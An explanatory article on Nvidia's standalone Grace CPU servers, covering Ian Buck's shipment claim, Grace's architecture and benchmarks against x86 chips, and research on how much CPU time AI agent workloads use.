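# Nvidia's standalone Grace CPU servers and its case for CPUs in AI agent data centers

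## What Nvidia said, and what a standalone CPU server is

Grace, announced in 2021, is Nvidia's first central processing unit (CPU) for data centers. Nvidia is better known for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and it sells many Grace CPUs as parts of GPU systems. It also sells Grace in standalone servers, which have no GPU. In July 2026, Nvidia executive Ian Buck said the company had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of these standalone servers. By then Nvidia was presenting CPUs as a central part of data centers that run AI agents, programs in which an AI model works through a task in steps and uses other software along the way.

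Buck's remark appeared on 21 July 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*, an article by the publication's senior CPU analyst, Jake Roach, after a visit to Nvidia's headquarters the week before. Buck said Nvidia had "shipped... let's put it in the hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers," which sounds like a rough estimate made on the spot. It could mean 200,000 servers or 900,000, and the article gives no breakdown by year or customer. The article also cites a firmer figure from May, when Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped more than 2.5 million Grace CPUs in total, but that figure counts chips, not standalone servers.

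Buck is Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, responsible for the products that go into the largest data centers ("hyperscale") and into supercomputers. Someone in that job should know the CPU business well, but also has a reason to make it sound big. According to the company biography that accompanies Buck's *AI Innovators Adopt NVIDIA Vera*, Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 after a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and invented CUDA, the software platform that lets programmers use GPUs for general computing. Promoting CPUs is a slightly unusual turn in Buck's career, since CUDA was meant to move work off the CPU.

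Buck also said customers used the Grace servers for "backend, data-rich operations, like the data processing," rather than for running web servers or for cloud work that calls for a "cheap, dollar-per-core" chip. These are not agent workloads, and Tom's Hardware likewise placed this demand before the recent rise of agents, so the shipment figure is limited evidence of demand from agents.

### CPUs, GPUs, cores and servers

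A CPU carries out a program's instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another, comparing the result with zero, and jumping to another part of the program if it is negative. Operating systems, databases, web browsers and compilers all consist of long sequences of such instructions. The part of the chip that works through a sequence is called a core. A chip with 72 cores, such as Grace, can work on at least 72 sequences at once, but the additional cores do not make a single sequence finish sooner.

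A GPU suits a different kind of problem. Krewell (2009), in an explainer that Nvidia has since updated, contrasted CPUs, which race through a series of tasks, with GPUs, which break a problem into thousands or millions of separate tasks and work on them at once. Graphics was the original case, because a screen has millions of pixels and the color of one rarely has to wait for the color of the next. Neural networks turned out to have a similar shape. Running one means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can happen in any order. (Krewell's description of a CPU as a chip with "just a few cores" fits a PC better than a modern server. Grace has 72, and its successor, Vera, has 88.)

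GPUs gain this parallelism by using weaker cores. GPU cores are less powerful than CPU cores and have less memory, according to an explainer from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A program in which each step depends on the one before would leave nearly all of a GPU idle.

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. In a data center it is usually a flat metal box in a rack, with processors, memory, network connections and often storage. A socket is the place on the circuit board that holds a CPU, and a dual-socket server has two CPUs that share the work. According to AWS, a server cannot run without a CPU, because the CPU handles the tasks that all the software on the machine requires. GPUs cannot replace it, but a server with CPUs and no GPU is a complete computer, and this was the ordinary kind of server until the AI boom.

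### Arm and x86

Every CPU executes a fixed set of instructions, encoded in a fixed binary format. Nearly all server CPUs use one of two instruction sets, x86 or Arm. Intel introduced x86 in 1978, and Intel and AMD make the x86 server chips. Arm originated at the British company Acorn Computers in 1985.

An x86 chip can add 5 to a number in memory with one instruction that names the memory location and the 5. An Arm chip normally needs three instructions to load the number into the core, add 5, and store the result. Arm's instructions are simpler, and in the 64-bit form that servers use they are all the same length, while x86 instructions range from 1 to 15 bytes. These differences don't make one family faster than the other, since speed depends a lot on how well engineers have built the particular core.

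For a buyer, the important difference is software. A program in x86 code will not run directly on an Arm chip, and Red Hat's *ARM vs. x86* says that computers of the two kinds "are not interchangeable." A buyer with the program's source code can usually recompile it for Arm, then test it and fix whatever breaks. If the program came from a supplier, the buyer has to wait for the supplier to do this or run the program through a translator and lose some speed. The very large data center companies write much of their own software, so the move should be easier for them than for an insurer or a hospital. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, a firm that installs Nvidia systems for businesses, said in Martin (2026), *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, that most corporate customers set a standard and stay with it, which makes an Arm-based machine "a heavier lift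 initially."

Arm's business model also differs, which is how Nvidia could enter the market. Arm Holdings, which owns the instruction set, licenses designs, and hardware manufacturers adapt them to their own devices, according to Red Hat. For Grace, Nvidia licensed a finished core from Arm, the Neoverse V2, and connected 72 copies of it with its own on-chip network. For Vera, it designed its own core, Olympus, which still runs Arm instructions.

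### Two ways to sell the same CPU

In a GPU server, the CPU is the host. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* (2026) lists its functions as task orchestration, memory management, scheduling and moving data to the GPUs. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, a CPU receives it from the network, converts the text into the numbers that the model takes as input, puts the request in a queue and gets the data to a GPU, which does the heavy arithmetic. The CPU then turns the output back into text and sends it to the user. If the host is slow at any of these steps, expensive GPUs sit idle.

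The other way is to sell the CPU in a server of its own, which is what "standalone" means in Buck's remark. Nvidia's names do not make the distinction easy to see, because the company uses "superchip" both for a module that joins a CPU to a GPU and for one that joins two CPUs. The Grace line on Nvidia's product page includes both:

| Product | Processors | Role of Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Grace CPU C1 | One Grace | Standalone |
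| Grace CPU Superchip | Two Grace, 144 cores in all | Standalone |
| GH200 Grace Hopper Superchip | Grace and a Hopper GPU | Host |
| GB200 NVL4 | Two Grace and four Blackwell GPUs | Host |

The number of Grace CPUs in a set of servers depends on which standalone product they use, because the C1 has one CPU and the Superchip has two. A hundred thousand servers would contain 100,000 Grace CPUs if each had one C1, or 200,000 if each had one Superchip.

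Vera follows the same pattern. At a March 2026 press session, transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Buck held up a dual-socket server board with two Vera CPUs and no GPU, and later pointed to a module with one Vera and two Rubin GPUs. He said computer makers could copy the CPU board or buy the bare chip. He also said that Vera began as a CPU to pair with Nvidia's GPUs, and that the qualities that made it a good host made it a good CPU to sell alone.

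A customer who orders a Grace Blackwell system has decided to buy Nvidia GPUs, and the Grace CPU comes on the same module. Intel and AMD may have lost a host CPU sale, but the customer didn't compare Grace with their server lines, Xeon and Epyc, as a product in its own right. An order for a server without GPUs doesn't tie the buyer to Nvidia, and the obvious choice is an x86 machine that runs all the buyer's existing programs. Wang (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, described this market as "long dominated by Intel and AMD." A large number of standalone Grace servers would therefore show that customers chose Nvidia when they could easily have bought x86. A large number of Grace CPUs would not show this, because many could have been sold with GPUs.

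Both Nvidia and its rivals supply host CPUs for Nvidia's GPU servers. Intel (2026) announced in March that its Xeon 6 would be the host in the DGX Rubin NVL8, an Nvidia-branded server, and gave the mature x86 software ecosystem as one of the reasons. Nvidia was promoting its own Vera CPU that same month. In December, Nvidia announced Vera as an option in its RTX Pro line of standard GPU servers. Intel and AMD CPUs had been the mainstay of that line, Martin reported, and the first Vera models were due in the first half of 2027. But in all these cases the customer is buying a GPU server, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs whichever CPU is used.

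Oracle's cloud shows that a provider can adopt Nvidia's CPUs and GPUs independently of each other. In October 2026, Oracle made standalone Vera CPUs generally available to its customers, according to *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026). It also planned clusters of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs with pairs of Intel Xeon 6 chips, rather than Nvidia CPUs, as hosts.

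Nvidia has not said that it wants every order for standalone servers. A journalist at the March session recalled that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had avoided positioning Vera as a drop-in replacement for x86. Buck agreed that "the world is not going to be served by one SKU of CPU" (a SKU is a product variant) and said that Vera is "not designed to be a dollar-per-vCPU chip." A vCPU, or virtual CPU, is the unit in which cloud companies rent out processor time, and much of that business depends on offering as many units as possible for the money. Buck said much the same about Grace in July. Nvidia therefore competes directly with Intel and AMD, but in the part of the server market where buyers will pay more for speed or for fast access to memory. The size of that part depends a good deal on agents.

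### What an AI agent does, and where the CPU comes in

In a simple chatbot, the model takes a question and produces an answer. An agent repeats a loop in which the model produces an instruction to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Nvidia gives web browsers, databases and code interpreters as typical tools.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a program that adds up a year of sales by month. The model, running on GPUs, writes a short Python program. The agent's software saves it as a file and starts the Python interpreter, which runs on a CPU. The program crashes because it refers to a column named "date," but the column in the user's spreadsheet is headed "order date." The agent's software adds the error message to the model's input. The model writes a corrected program, and the CPU runs it and produces the twelve totals.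 The GPUs generated only the text of the two programs. CPUs did everything else, including reading the spreadsheet and catching the error, and they have done this kind of work for decades.

The same loop occurs while a company is training a model to write code. In March, Buck gave the example of a half-trained model writing a program for the Fibonacci series. "We're not going to run that Python on the GPU," he said, according to a Tom's Hardware transcript of the session. A CPU opens a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where a faulty program can do no damage), boots a copy of the Linux operating system, starts Python and runs the code. It then scores the attempt on criteria such as accuracy, length and whether the program crashed, and the score goes back to the GPUs for the next round of training. Nvidia argues that the CPU should be fast because the GPUs may have to wait for it. The length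 of the wait has to be measured, and it varies a lot with the task.

The agent's tools can run on the host CPU, if it has cores to spare, or on a separate CPU server elsewhere in the data center that sends its results to the GPU server over the network. That separate server can use an x86 chip instead of one from Nvidia. In a July 2026 post promoting Vera for agents, Nvidia recommends the same CPU design in both places, arguing that a data center is simpler to run with "one architecture and one toolchain." This gives a customer with many Vera hosts a reason to buy Vera servers too, though a customer with a lot of x86 software could use the same reasoning to stay with Intel or AMD.

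Buck's statement therefore raises two questions. The first is how many standalone Grace servers exist, which company disclosures, customers' announcements and sales figures can help answer. The second is whether agents make CPUs central to data centers, which requires measuring where the time goes when agents run. Answering one would not settle the other. Nvidia could have shipped every server Buck had in mind to customers who wanted faster data processing and ran no agents, and even if agents created enormous demand for CPUs, Intel and AMD could meet most of it.

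## Grace from 2021 to 2025: how the chip works and who bought it without a GPU

When Nvidia announced Grace in April 2021, its GPU servers ran on other companies' CPUs, mostly AMD's Epyc. Smith (2021) wrote in *NVIDIA Unveils Grace* that those CPUs were fast at general computing, but the connection between CPU and GPU was a bottleneck. Nvidia's GPUs could exchange data with each other over NVLink, the company's own fast connection. But they had to use PCI Express (PCIe), the industry's standard connection for add-in cards, to reach the CPU and the server's main memory.

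In slides for its launch keynote, Nvidia gave memory bandwidths for a server with one x86 CPU and four GPUs. The GPUs could read their own memory at a combined 8,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and the CPU could read main memory at 200 GB/s. But each GPU's PCIe link carried 16 GB/s, so the four GPUs together could read only 64 GB/s from main memory. A Grace CPU for every GPU, connected by NVLink, would raise that total to 2,000 GB/s, about 30 times as much.

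ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, objected that Nvidia was "cheating a bit" because the PCIe generation in Nvidia's GPUs at the time carried 32 GB/s in each direction, twice the figure on the slide. Using the higher figure would cut the gain to about 16 times. PCIe was still a bottleneck, since four links at 32 GB/s carry 128 GB/s, less than the CPU's memory could supply and a tiny fraction of what the GPUs could take in.

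The link matters most when an AI model is too big for the GPU's memory. *NVIDIA Grace*, a presentation by Nvidia engineer Evans at the 2022 Hot Chips conference, puts the size of the language model GPT-3 at 175 GB, at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's Hopper GPU of that year had 80 GB of memory. Reading the whole model from main memory would take about 11 seconds at 16 GB/s, 5.5 seconds at 32 GB/s and 0.4 seconds over the link that Nvidia built for Grace.

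Nvidia couldn't just buy a CPU with a faster link. AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Live Blog* (2021) summarized the company's reasoning as "no x86 CPU has NVLink." IBM's POWER9 had NVLink, but IBM left it out of the next generation. Nvidia's previous attempt at a data center CPU, Project Denver, used cores Nvidia designed itself and never got beyond mobile chips. Smith thought Grace was much safer because Nvidia was licensing the cores from Arm and mainly had to get the memory and the connections right.

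### Inside the chip

**Cores.** Each of Grace's 72 Neoverse V2 cores has 1 megabyte (MB) of private level-2 cache, a small, fast memory for data it has used recently or is likely to need soon. It also has four vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Each unit is 128 bits wide, enough for two numbers in the 64-bit format common in scientific work. University of Exeter RSE's *NVIDIA Grace CPU Superchip*, a guide for researchers, multiplies this out. Two numbers, four units and two operations (a multiplication and an addition) make 16 operations per clock cycle. For a module with two Grace CPUs at 3.1 gigahertz, that gives

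$$144 \text{ cores} \times 3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \approx 7.1 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, or 7.1 teraflops. An Intel server core of the same period had two 512-bit units, according to Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*. That is twice the total width, and it puts Grace at a disadvantage in programs that do little besides arithmetic.

Nvidia's Scalable Coherency Fabric connects the cores in a grid, with 114 MB of shared cache spread across it in slices. When a core needs data that is not in its private cache, it sends a request over the grid to the right slice or to a memory controller. "Coherency" means that when one core changes a value, the others do not keep using an old copy. Nvidia gives the fabric's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can cross between the two halves of the grid, as 3.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). This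 is about six times what the chip's memory can deliver, so the fabric should rarely be the limit when all the cores are reading memory.

All 72 cores sit on a single piece of silicon, whereas AMD and Intel assemble their large server CPUs from several smaller pieces, called chiplets. The single-piece design helps when only some of the cores are in use. Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) found in *NVIDIA Vera* that the choice of cores made no difference on Grace, but affected memory speed a good deal on the AMD and Intel chips they tested.

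**Memory.** LPDDR5X is a low-power type of memory developed for phones and laptops. Nvidia added error correction, which servers need, and placed the memory on the same module as the CPU. Each Grace has 32 memory channels, each 2 bytes wide and making about 8.5 billion transfers per second, which comes to 546 GB/s. Evans compared this with the ordinary server memory of the time (DDR5) and with the stacked memory that GPUs use (HBM2e):

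| | HBM2e | DDR5, 8 channels | LPDDR5X, 32 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capacity | 64 GB | 4,000 GB | 512 GB |
| Maximum bandwidth | 1,800 GB/s | 358 GB/s | 546 GB/s |
| Power per GB/s (relative) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Cost per GB (relative) | More than 3 | 1 | 1 |

Grace gets about 50% more bandwidth than a DDR5 design at a similar cost per gigabyte, but holds less memory. A company that keeps a 2-terabyte database in memory on one machine could not move it to a Grace server. Grace's memory is also fixed at purchase, whereas the owner of a normal server can add more later.

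Nvidia's product page lists the memory's power draw as about 16 watts at 500 GB/s, a fifth of what DDR5 would need. Evans's table gives a factor of eight because it compares power at the same bandwidth. Grace's memory also moves 1.5 times as much data, so an eighth becomes roughly a fifth. The largest memory option, 480 GB, runs at 384 GB/s, while the 120 and 240 GB options run at 512 GB/s. Moore and colleagues measured 449 GB/s on a Grace with 120 GB.

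NVLink-C2C ("chip-to-chip") connects Grace to a GPU or to a second Grace. Counting both directions, it carries 900 GB/s, compared with 128 GB/s for a full-width PCIe link of the same generation. Evans put NVLink-C2C's energy use at 1.3 picojoules per bit, which works out to about 9 watts at full speed. The link also lets the two processors share memory. According to Nvidia's description of Grace Hopper, a GPU program can read data directly from Grace's memory without first copying it. When the link joins two Grace CPUs, all 144 cores can use the memory of both.

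Two Grace CPUs and their memory are rated at 500 watts in total. The single-CPU version can run at 140 to 250 watts. The two-CPU x86 servers that the University of Bristol tested against Grace were rated at 450 to 700 watts for the processors alone.

Much of the original reason for Grace doesn't apply to a server without a GPU. There, NVLink-C2C only joins two CPUs, and the single-CPU version doesn't have it. The buyer gets a lot of memory bandwidth for relatively little power, along with cores that any other chipmaker could license from Arm.

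### From host CPU to standalone product

At first, Nvidia had no public plans for such a server. In 2021, Smith described Grace as an internal product for Nvidia's larger systems and wrote that the company was not trying to compete directly with Intel's Xeon or AMD's Epyc.

That changed on 22 March 2022, when Nvidia announced the Grace CPU Superchip, a module with two Grace CPUs and no GPU. Customers could use it in "standalone CPU-only systems" or add Hopper GPUs, according to Nvidia's press release. The release estimated a score of 740 for the module on SPECrate2017_int_base, a standard test of how much ordinary integer work a machine gets through, against 460 for the two AMD CPUs in Nvidia's own DGX A100 server. Those AMD chips were already a generation old. AMD's newer Epycs had posted scores of 382 to 424, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Arm-Powered Grace CPU Debuts, Claims 10X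 More Performance Than x86 Servers*, so a pair might have matched or beaten the Superchip. (The comparison is loose, because Nvidia used the same general-purpose compiler for both machines, and chipmakers' published scores often come from specially tuned ones.)

In May 2022 Nvidia presented server designs for manufacturers such as Asus, Supermicro and Foxconn to build. One design, meant for scientific computing, had no GPUs. AIwire's *Nvidia Introduces Arm-based Grace Server Designs for AI, HPC, Cloud* reported that four of the design's two-CPU boards fit in one chassis about 9 centimeters high. Such a chassis contains eight Grace CPUs and could be counted as one server or four.

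At the same event, Paresh Kharya, a senior director of product management at Nvidia, said the company would continue to support both x86 and Arm CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outs Grace CPU Superchip Arm Server Lineup, Ships in Early 2023* (2022). He said x86 was "pretty much all of the market" for Nvidia's GPUs, and that all the types of server launching with Grace were already available with x86. Nvidia had little choice but to keep supporting x86, since Grace systems were not due until 2023 and its GPUs needed host CPUs in the meantime.

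Evans wrote in slides that August that "Grace is always paired," meaning with a GPU or another Grace. Later, at a Wells Fargo investor event, someone asked Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, whether there was a market for just an Arm-based CPU from Nvidia, and she answered that there was "an opportunity for just a Grace." Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Open To Releasing Arm-Based Grace CPU As A Standalone Product*, took this as a hint that Nvidia might sell the chip singly, since the existing CPU-only module required customers to buy two. Kress had not committed to this, but Nvidia later offered a single-CPU version, the Grace CPU C1, for cloud, storage and telecoms equipment.

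Standalone Grace products contain either two Grace CPUs (the Superchip) or one (the C1). In GPU systems, Grace serves as the host CPU. Grace Hopper has one Grace for each GPU, and Grace Blackwell has one for every two. The GB200 NVL72, the rack-sized version of Grace Blackwell, has 36 Grace CPUs and 72 GPUs.

### Supercomputers with CPU-only nodes

Research centers are the best-documented buyers of Grace without a GPU because they publish what they install. A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, that work together on a problem over a fast network.

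Isambard 3, at the University of Bristol in England, has 384 nodes, each with one Grace CPU Superchip, for a total of 768 Grace CPUs and 55,296 cores. It has been in regular use since January 2025. *Early results from Isambard 3* (McIntosh-Smith and Green, 2025) puts its power consumption at about 300 kilowatts and its speed at about 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion operations per second), just short of a place on the November 2024 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It cost £10 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Cutting-edge research boost as GW4 Isambard 3 supercomputer goes online*, or around £26,000 per node, including a share of the network and storage.

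Green, Gilham and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Evaluation of the NVIDIA Grace Superchip in the HPE/Cray XD Isambard 3* that Bristol chose Grace for its energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. But Bristol was not a typical customer. It had already done much of the work of moving software from x86, because the first Isambard, in 2018, also used Arm chips.

Compilers from HPE, Arm and Nvidia still caused trouble, and the team settled on the open-source GCC for its tests. McIntosh-Smith and Green also list "signed vs unsigned char" among the problems users had to fix. In the programming language C, a variable of type "char" can normally hold negative numbers on x86 but not on Arm under Linux. A program that stores −1 in one and later checks for a negative value works on an x86 server, but on Grace it reads 255 and continues without reporting an error.

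The Vista supercomputer in Texas has 180 nodes with two Grace CPUs each, plus 560 Grace Hopper nodes, according to *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture with OpenMP First-Touch Style* (2025). The Barcelona Supercomputing Center also put CPU-only Grace nodes into an experimental part of its MareNostrum 5 system, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia's "Grace" Arm CPU Holds Its Own Against X86 For HPC*.

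Isambard 3 and Vista together have 564 CPU-only nodes. Even if Buck's "hundreds of thousands" meant only 200,000, that is about 350 times as many. Other research centers can't plausibly account for the difference, because Venieri and colleagues counted Grace in only 25 of the 500 systems on the June 2026 TOP500 list, including machines where it is the host for GPUs. Most of the servers Buck had in mind must be in commercial data centers, such as those of Meta, whose use of standalone Grace became public in early 2026.

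Commercial buyers are much harder to trace for the years before that. Nvidia has named the financial software company Murex, the optimization software company Gurobi and the oil company Petrobras as customers for "Grace CPUs and NVIDIA GH200 solutions", without separating the two products. Petrobras did use the CPU to solve equations in its oil reservoir simulations. According to Nvidia's product page, this work ran up to 4.5 times faster than on x86 alternatives, though the typical gain may have been smaller.

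### How Grace compared with x86 chips

Most independent tests of Grace use scientific computing programs that simulate weather, airflow or molecules. These programs are closer to the heavy data processing Buck described than to web servers or the small Python jobs of an AI agent.

Simakov and colleagues (2024), in *First Impressions of the NVIDIA Grace CPU Superchip and NVIDIA Grace Hopper*, tested early samples and compared them with Intel, AMD and other Arm machines at several computing centers. The toughest opponent was a two-CPU server with Intel's Xeon Max, a version of the Sapphire Rapids chip with HBM memory. Against it, the Grace Superchip was

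- 9% faster at Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations,
- 17% slower at multiplying matrices,
- 6% slower at Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into frequencies,
- 7% faster at OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and
- 6% to 18% slower at GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules.

This is a respectable result for a first server CPU, though not the doubling Nvidia advertised. Nvidia's claim was about performance per watt, and the study only estimated energy use from the chips' power ratings. The comparison with AMD is less reliable. A reader of The Next Platform's article pointed out that the AMD server's Linpack score of 2.1 teraflops was about half what such servers usually reach. Someone who seems to have worked on the study replied that they had run the same problem size on every machine, whereas record Linpack scores normally come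 from choosing the best size for each machine.

At the same 2024 conference, the Barcelona center reported larger gains over its old machine, MareNostrum 4, whose 24-core Intel Skylake chips dated from 2017. With equal numbers of cores, Grace was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast on Alya, the center's own engineering simulator, 2.8 times as fast on an ocean model and 4.5 times as fast on OpenFOAM. Replacing MareNostrum 4 with a new x86 machine would also have brought a large gain.

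In Bristol's own study, Green and colleagues measured the performance a researcher would get without special tuning. They built each program with GCC and ran it on Isambard 3 and on small groups of x86 nodes attached to the same system. Grace reached almost 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth per node, and only the Xeon Max had comparable bandwidth. This helped in OpenFOAM, where Grace was more than twice as fast as a node with two AMD Milan chips from 2021. Grace also did well on CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials.

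Grace did less well on other programs. AMD's 128-core Bergamo chip beat it on Neutral, a neutron simulation that jumps around in memory and so gains little from bandwidth. Grace was also not the fastest on TeaLeaf, a heat-flow program that should have suited it. The test problem was small enough to benefit from large caches, and the AMD nodes had more cache than Grace. Grace had no clear lead in the larger of two GROMACS tests, which the team attributed to GROMACS's relatively new support for Arm. CP2K, another molecular simulator, ran well on one Grace node but gained little when the team added more, although the x86 machines slowed down with added nodes.

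Green and colleagues called Grace a "workhorse" with no significant limitation. I am a little more cautious about the comparison, because three of the five x86 nodes had 64 cores each against Grace's 144, and bigger versions of those chips existed.

By late 2024, AMD and Intel had newer server chips on the market, and Moore and colleagues later compared two of them, each with 96 cores, with Grace. A single Grace chip still had more memory bandwidth than AMD's Turin (449 GB/s against 332), but less than Intel's Granite Rapids (553 GB/s). Across six scientific programs, Granite Rapids was on average 1.72 times as fast as Grace, a bigger lead than having one-third more cores would explain. Very strong results on GROMACS and CASTEP raised Intel's average. On CASTEP, Granite Rapids was 2.34 times as fast as Grace, and Turin was 1.63 times as fast. The gaps were much narrower on the main calculation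 in CP2K, where Granite Rapids was 1.28 times as fast and Turin 1.03 times. Grace beat both newer chips on one test of simple arithmetic, which the team could not explain. A customer choosing a CPU for scientific work in 2025 could therefore still pick Grace for its low power consumption, but it no longer had the fastest memory or the best overall speed.

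## Why AI agents use more CPU time, and what measurements show

Scientific programs like those used to test Grace can keep every core of a CPU busy for hours. An AI agent instead gives the CPU many short jobs, with gaps between them while the model runs on a GPU. How much a faster CPU helps depends on how long those jobs take and whether the core spends that time calculating or waiting.

### The agent loop, step by step

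A program called a harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, controls an agent's loop and runs on a CPU. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. A CPU in the model's server splits this text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the GPU generates a short reply that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool in a sandbox, also on a CPU, then adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.

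The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 12 to 62 rounds on average in most of the setups tested. One model got stuck in a series of failed file edits and took 786 rounds on a single task.

The conversation gets longer every round, but the GPU doesn't have to process all of it again because the server keeps the results of earlier processing in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, 85% to 99.5% of the input came from this cache, and the GPU spent more than 90% of its working time generating new tokens.

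Reinforcement learning, the kind of training Buck described in March, runs the same loop on a much larger scale and scores each attempt. Each attempt needs its own sandbox because attempts change files and would otherwise interfere with each other. With eight attempts at each of 500 problems, the CPUs have to run 4,000 sandboxes. In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs can't update the model until even the slowest attempt has a score.

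In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 39 command-line tasks on a desktop Intel chip, replaying a model's recorded answers so that every run was identical. With the cores at 2.5 gigahertz, the median task spent 12 seconds outside the model, but the slowest 5% spent at least about 109 seconds. At 5.5 gigahertz, these figures fell to 10 and 82 seconds. The slow tasks sped up more than the typical one, so fast cores may help more in training than in everyday use.

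### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a task needs 36 seconds of GPU work and 24 seconds of CPU work, and each step must finish before the next can start on the other chip. The task then takes 60 seconds.

| | GPU time | CPU time | Total | CPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 s | 24 s | 60 s | 40% |
| CPU time halved | 36 s | 12 s | 48 s | 25% |
| GPU time halved | 18 s | 24 s | 42 s | 57% |

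Halving the GPU time saves more than halving the CPU time, because the GPU takes more of the total. But the CPU then accounts for more than half of the remaining time, so the next GPU improvement will save less. The best argument for faster CPUs in AI data centers is that GPUs improve quickly, so the rest of the task takes up a growing share of the time.

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran the same agents on a server with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU and on one with a faster H200. A coding agent spent 25% to 38% of its time running commands and Python code on the first server, and up to 65% on the second. The CPU also changed, from an Intel Xeon to Grace, so the faster GPU may not explain the whole increase.

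The 60-second task doesn't use the GPU for 24 seconds. That would be an expensive waste if the GPU served only one agent, but it can process other requests in the meantime. Suppose two such agents share a GPU that handles one request at a time, and each starts a new task as soon as it finishes the last. Two tasks need 72 seconds of GPU time, so the GPU is always busy and each task takes 72 seconds. Halving the CPU time wouldn't shorten the tasks, because both agents would wait longer for the GPU.

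GPUs process several requests together, but each one then takes longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent operated a desktop computer. When the GPU handled one request at a time, the model took 7 milliseconds per token, and the desktop was the slowest part of the system. With four requests at a time, the model took 30 milliseconds per token and became the slowest part.

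Memory limits how many agents can share a GPU, because each agent's KV cache has to stay on the GPU while its tools run. Yuan and colleagues served a model with 27 billion parameters on two H100 GPUs. With up to 15 agents at once, 99% of the input was already in the server's cache. With 20, only 17% was, so the server had to reprocess the rest, and each agent's output fell from 30 tokens per second to 17. A faster CPU would help, because agents whose tools finish sooner free their GPU memory earlier.

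Too many simultaneous requests can also overload the CPU, leaving the GPU short of work. Raj and colleagues allowed up to 256 requests at a time on a server with one Grace CPU and one H200 GPU. At 13 new requests per second, the CPU had about three times as much work as it could handle. Limiting the server to 64 requests at a time raised its output by a factor of 1.7. Better scheduling may therefore fix much of the problem, so an idle GPU doesn't prove that the operator needs a better CPU.

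### How much time and energy goes to tools

Chip makers helped to write or fund some of this research. The study by Raj and colleagues has five authors, two of whom work at Intel. One of those two, Souvik Kundu, also co-wrote the study by Yuan and colleagues, which AMD helped to fund. Microsoft Research Asia co-wrote and partly funded *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), and Chang's co-authors include employees of Alibaba and ByteDance. Microsoft and Alibaba both design some of their own server CPUs. The study by Adiletta and colleagues and *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) list only university authors.

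Five of the studies measured how an agent's time divides between the model and everything else:

| Study | Hardware | Tasks | Time outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | 64-core Intel Xeon with RTX Pro 6000; 72-core Grace with H200 | Document retrieval, web search, coding, math, chemistry | 12% to 89% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 24-core Intel desktop chip; one model in the cloud, one on a local GPU | 144 coding tasks | 55% to 60%, including start-up |
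| Yuan and colleagues | Intel Xeon with two H100s | Data analysis, coding, command-line work, general questions | 2% to 29% |
| Choi and colleagues | 24 virtual cores of an AMD Epyc; model in the cloud | Document retrieval, web search, coding | 39% (coding) to 62% (retrieval) |
| Chang and colleagues | Mostly one Nvidia GPU server, with most models in the cloud | Ten applications, from coding to office work | Largest or joint-largest part in five of the ten |

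The 89% comes from an agent that answers questions from a 115-gigabyte collection of documents. Raj and colleagues had the CPU compare each question with the whole collection, whereas many real systems use an index to skip most of it. For their web search agent, they chose a summarizing program that runs on the CPU instead of one that uses a language model. Their models were also fairly small, at no more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models tend to be slower, which increases the GPU's share of the running time. When Chang and colleagues switched two parts of a research agent to a slower model, the models' share of its running time rose from 38% to 49%.

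Also, only some of the time spent outside the model is CPU time. One of Chang's applications does machine learning research, and the experiments it started took 90% of its time but ran in sandboxes with GPUs. Yuan and colleagues counted a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts, as a tool, even though it spends much of its time using the model. On one set of general questions, calls to sub-agents lasted more than five minutes on average in three of the four setups. The CPU's share was therefore smaller than the 29% at the top of their range.

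In Zheng's study, start-up accounted for much of the 55% to 60%. Preparing the sandbox and launching the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, mostly because the sandbox software had to change the ownership of files in multi-gigabyte images. A company could do much of this before the user's request arrives. Once the agent was running, tools took 20% of the time with one model and 35% with the other.

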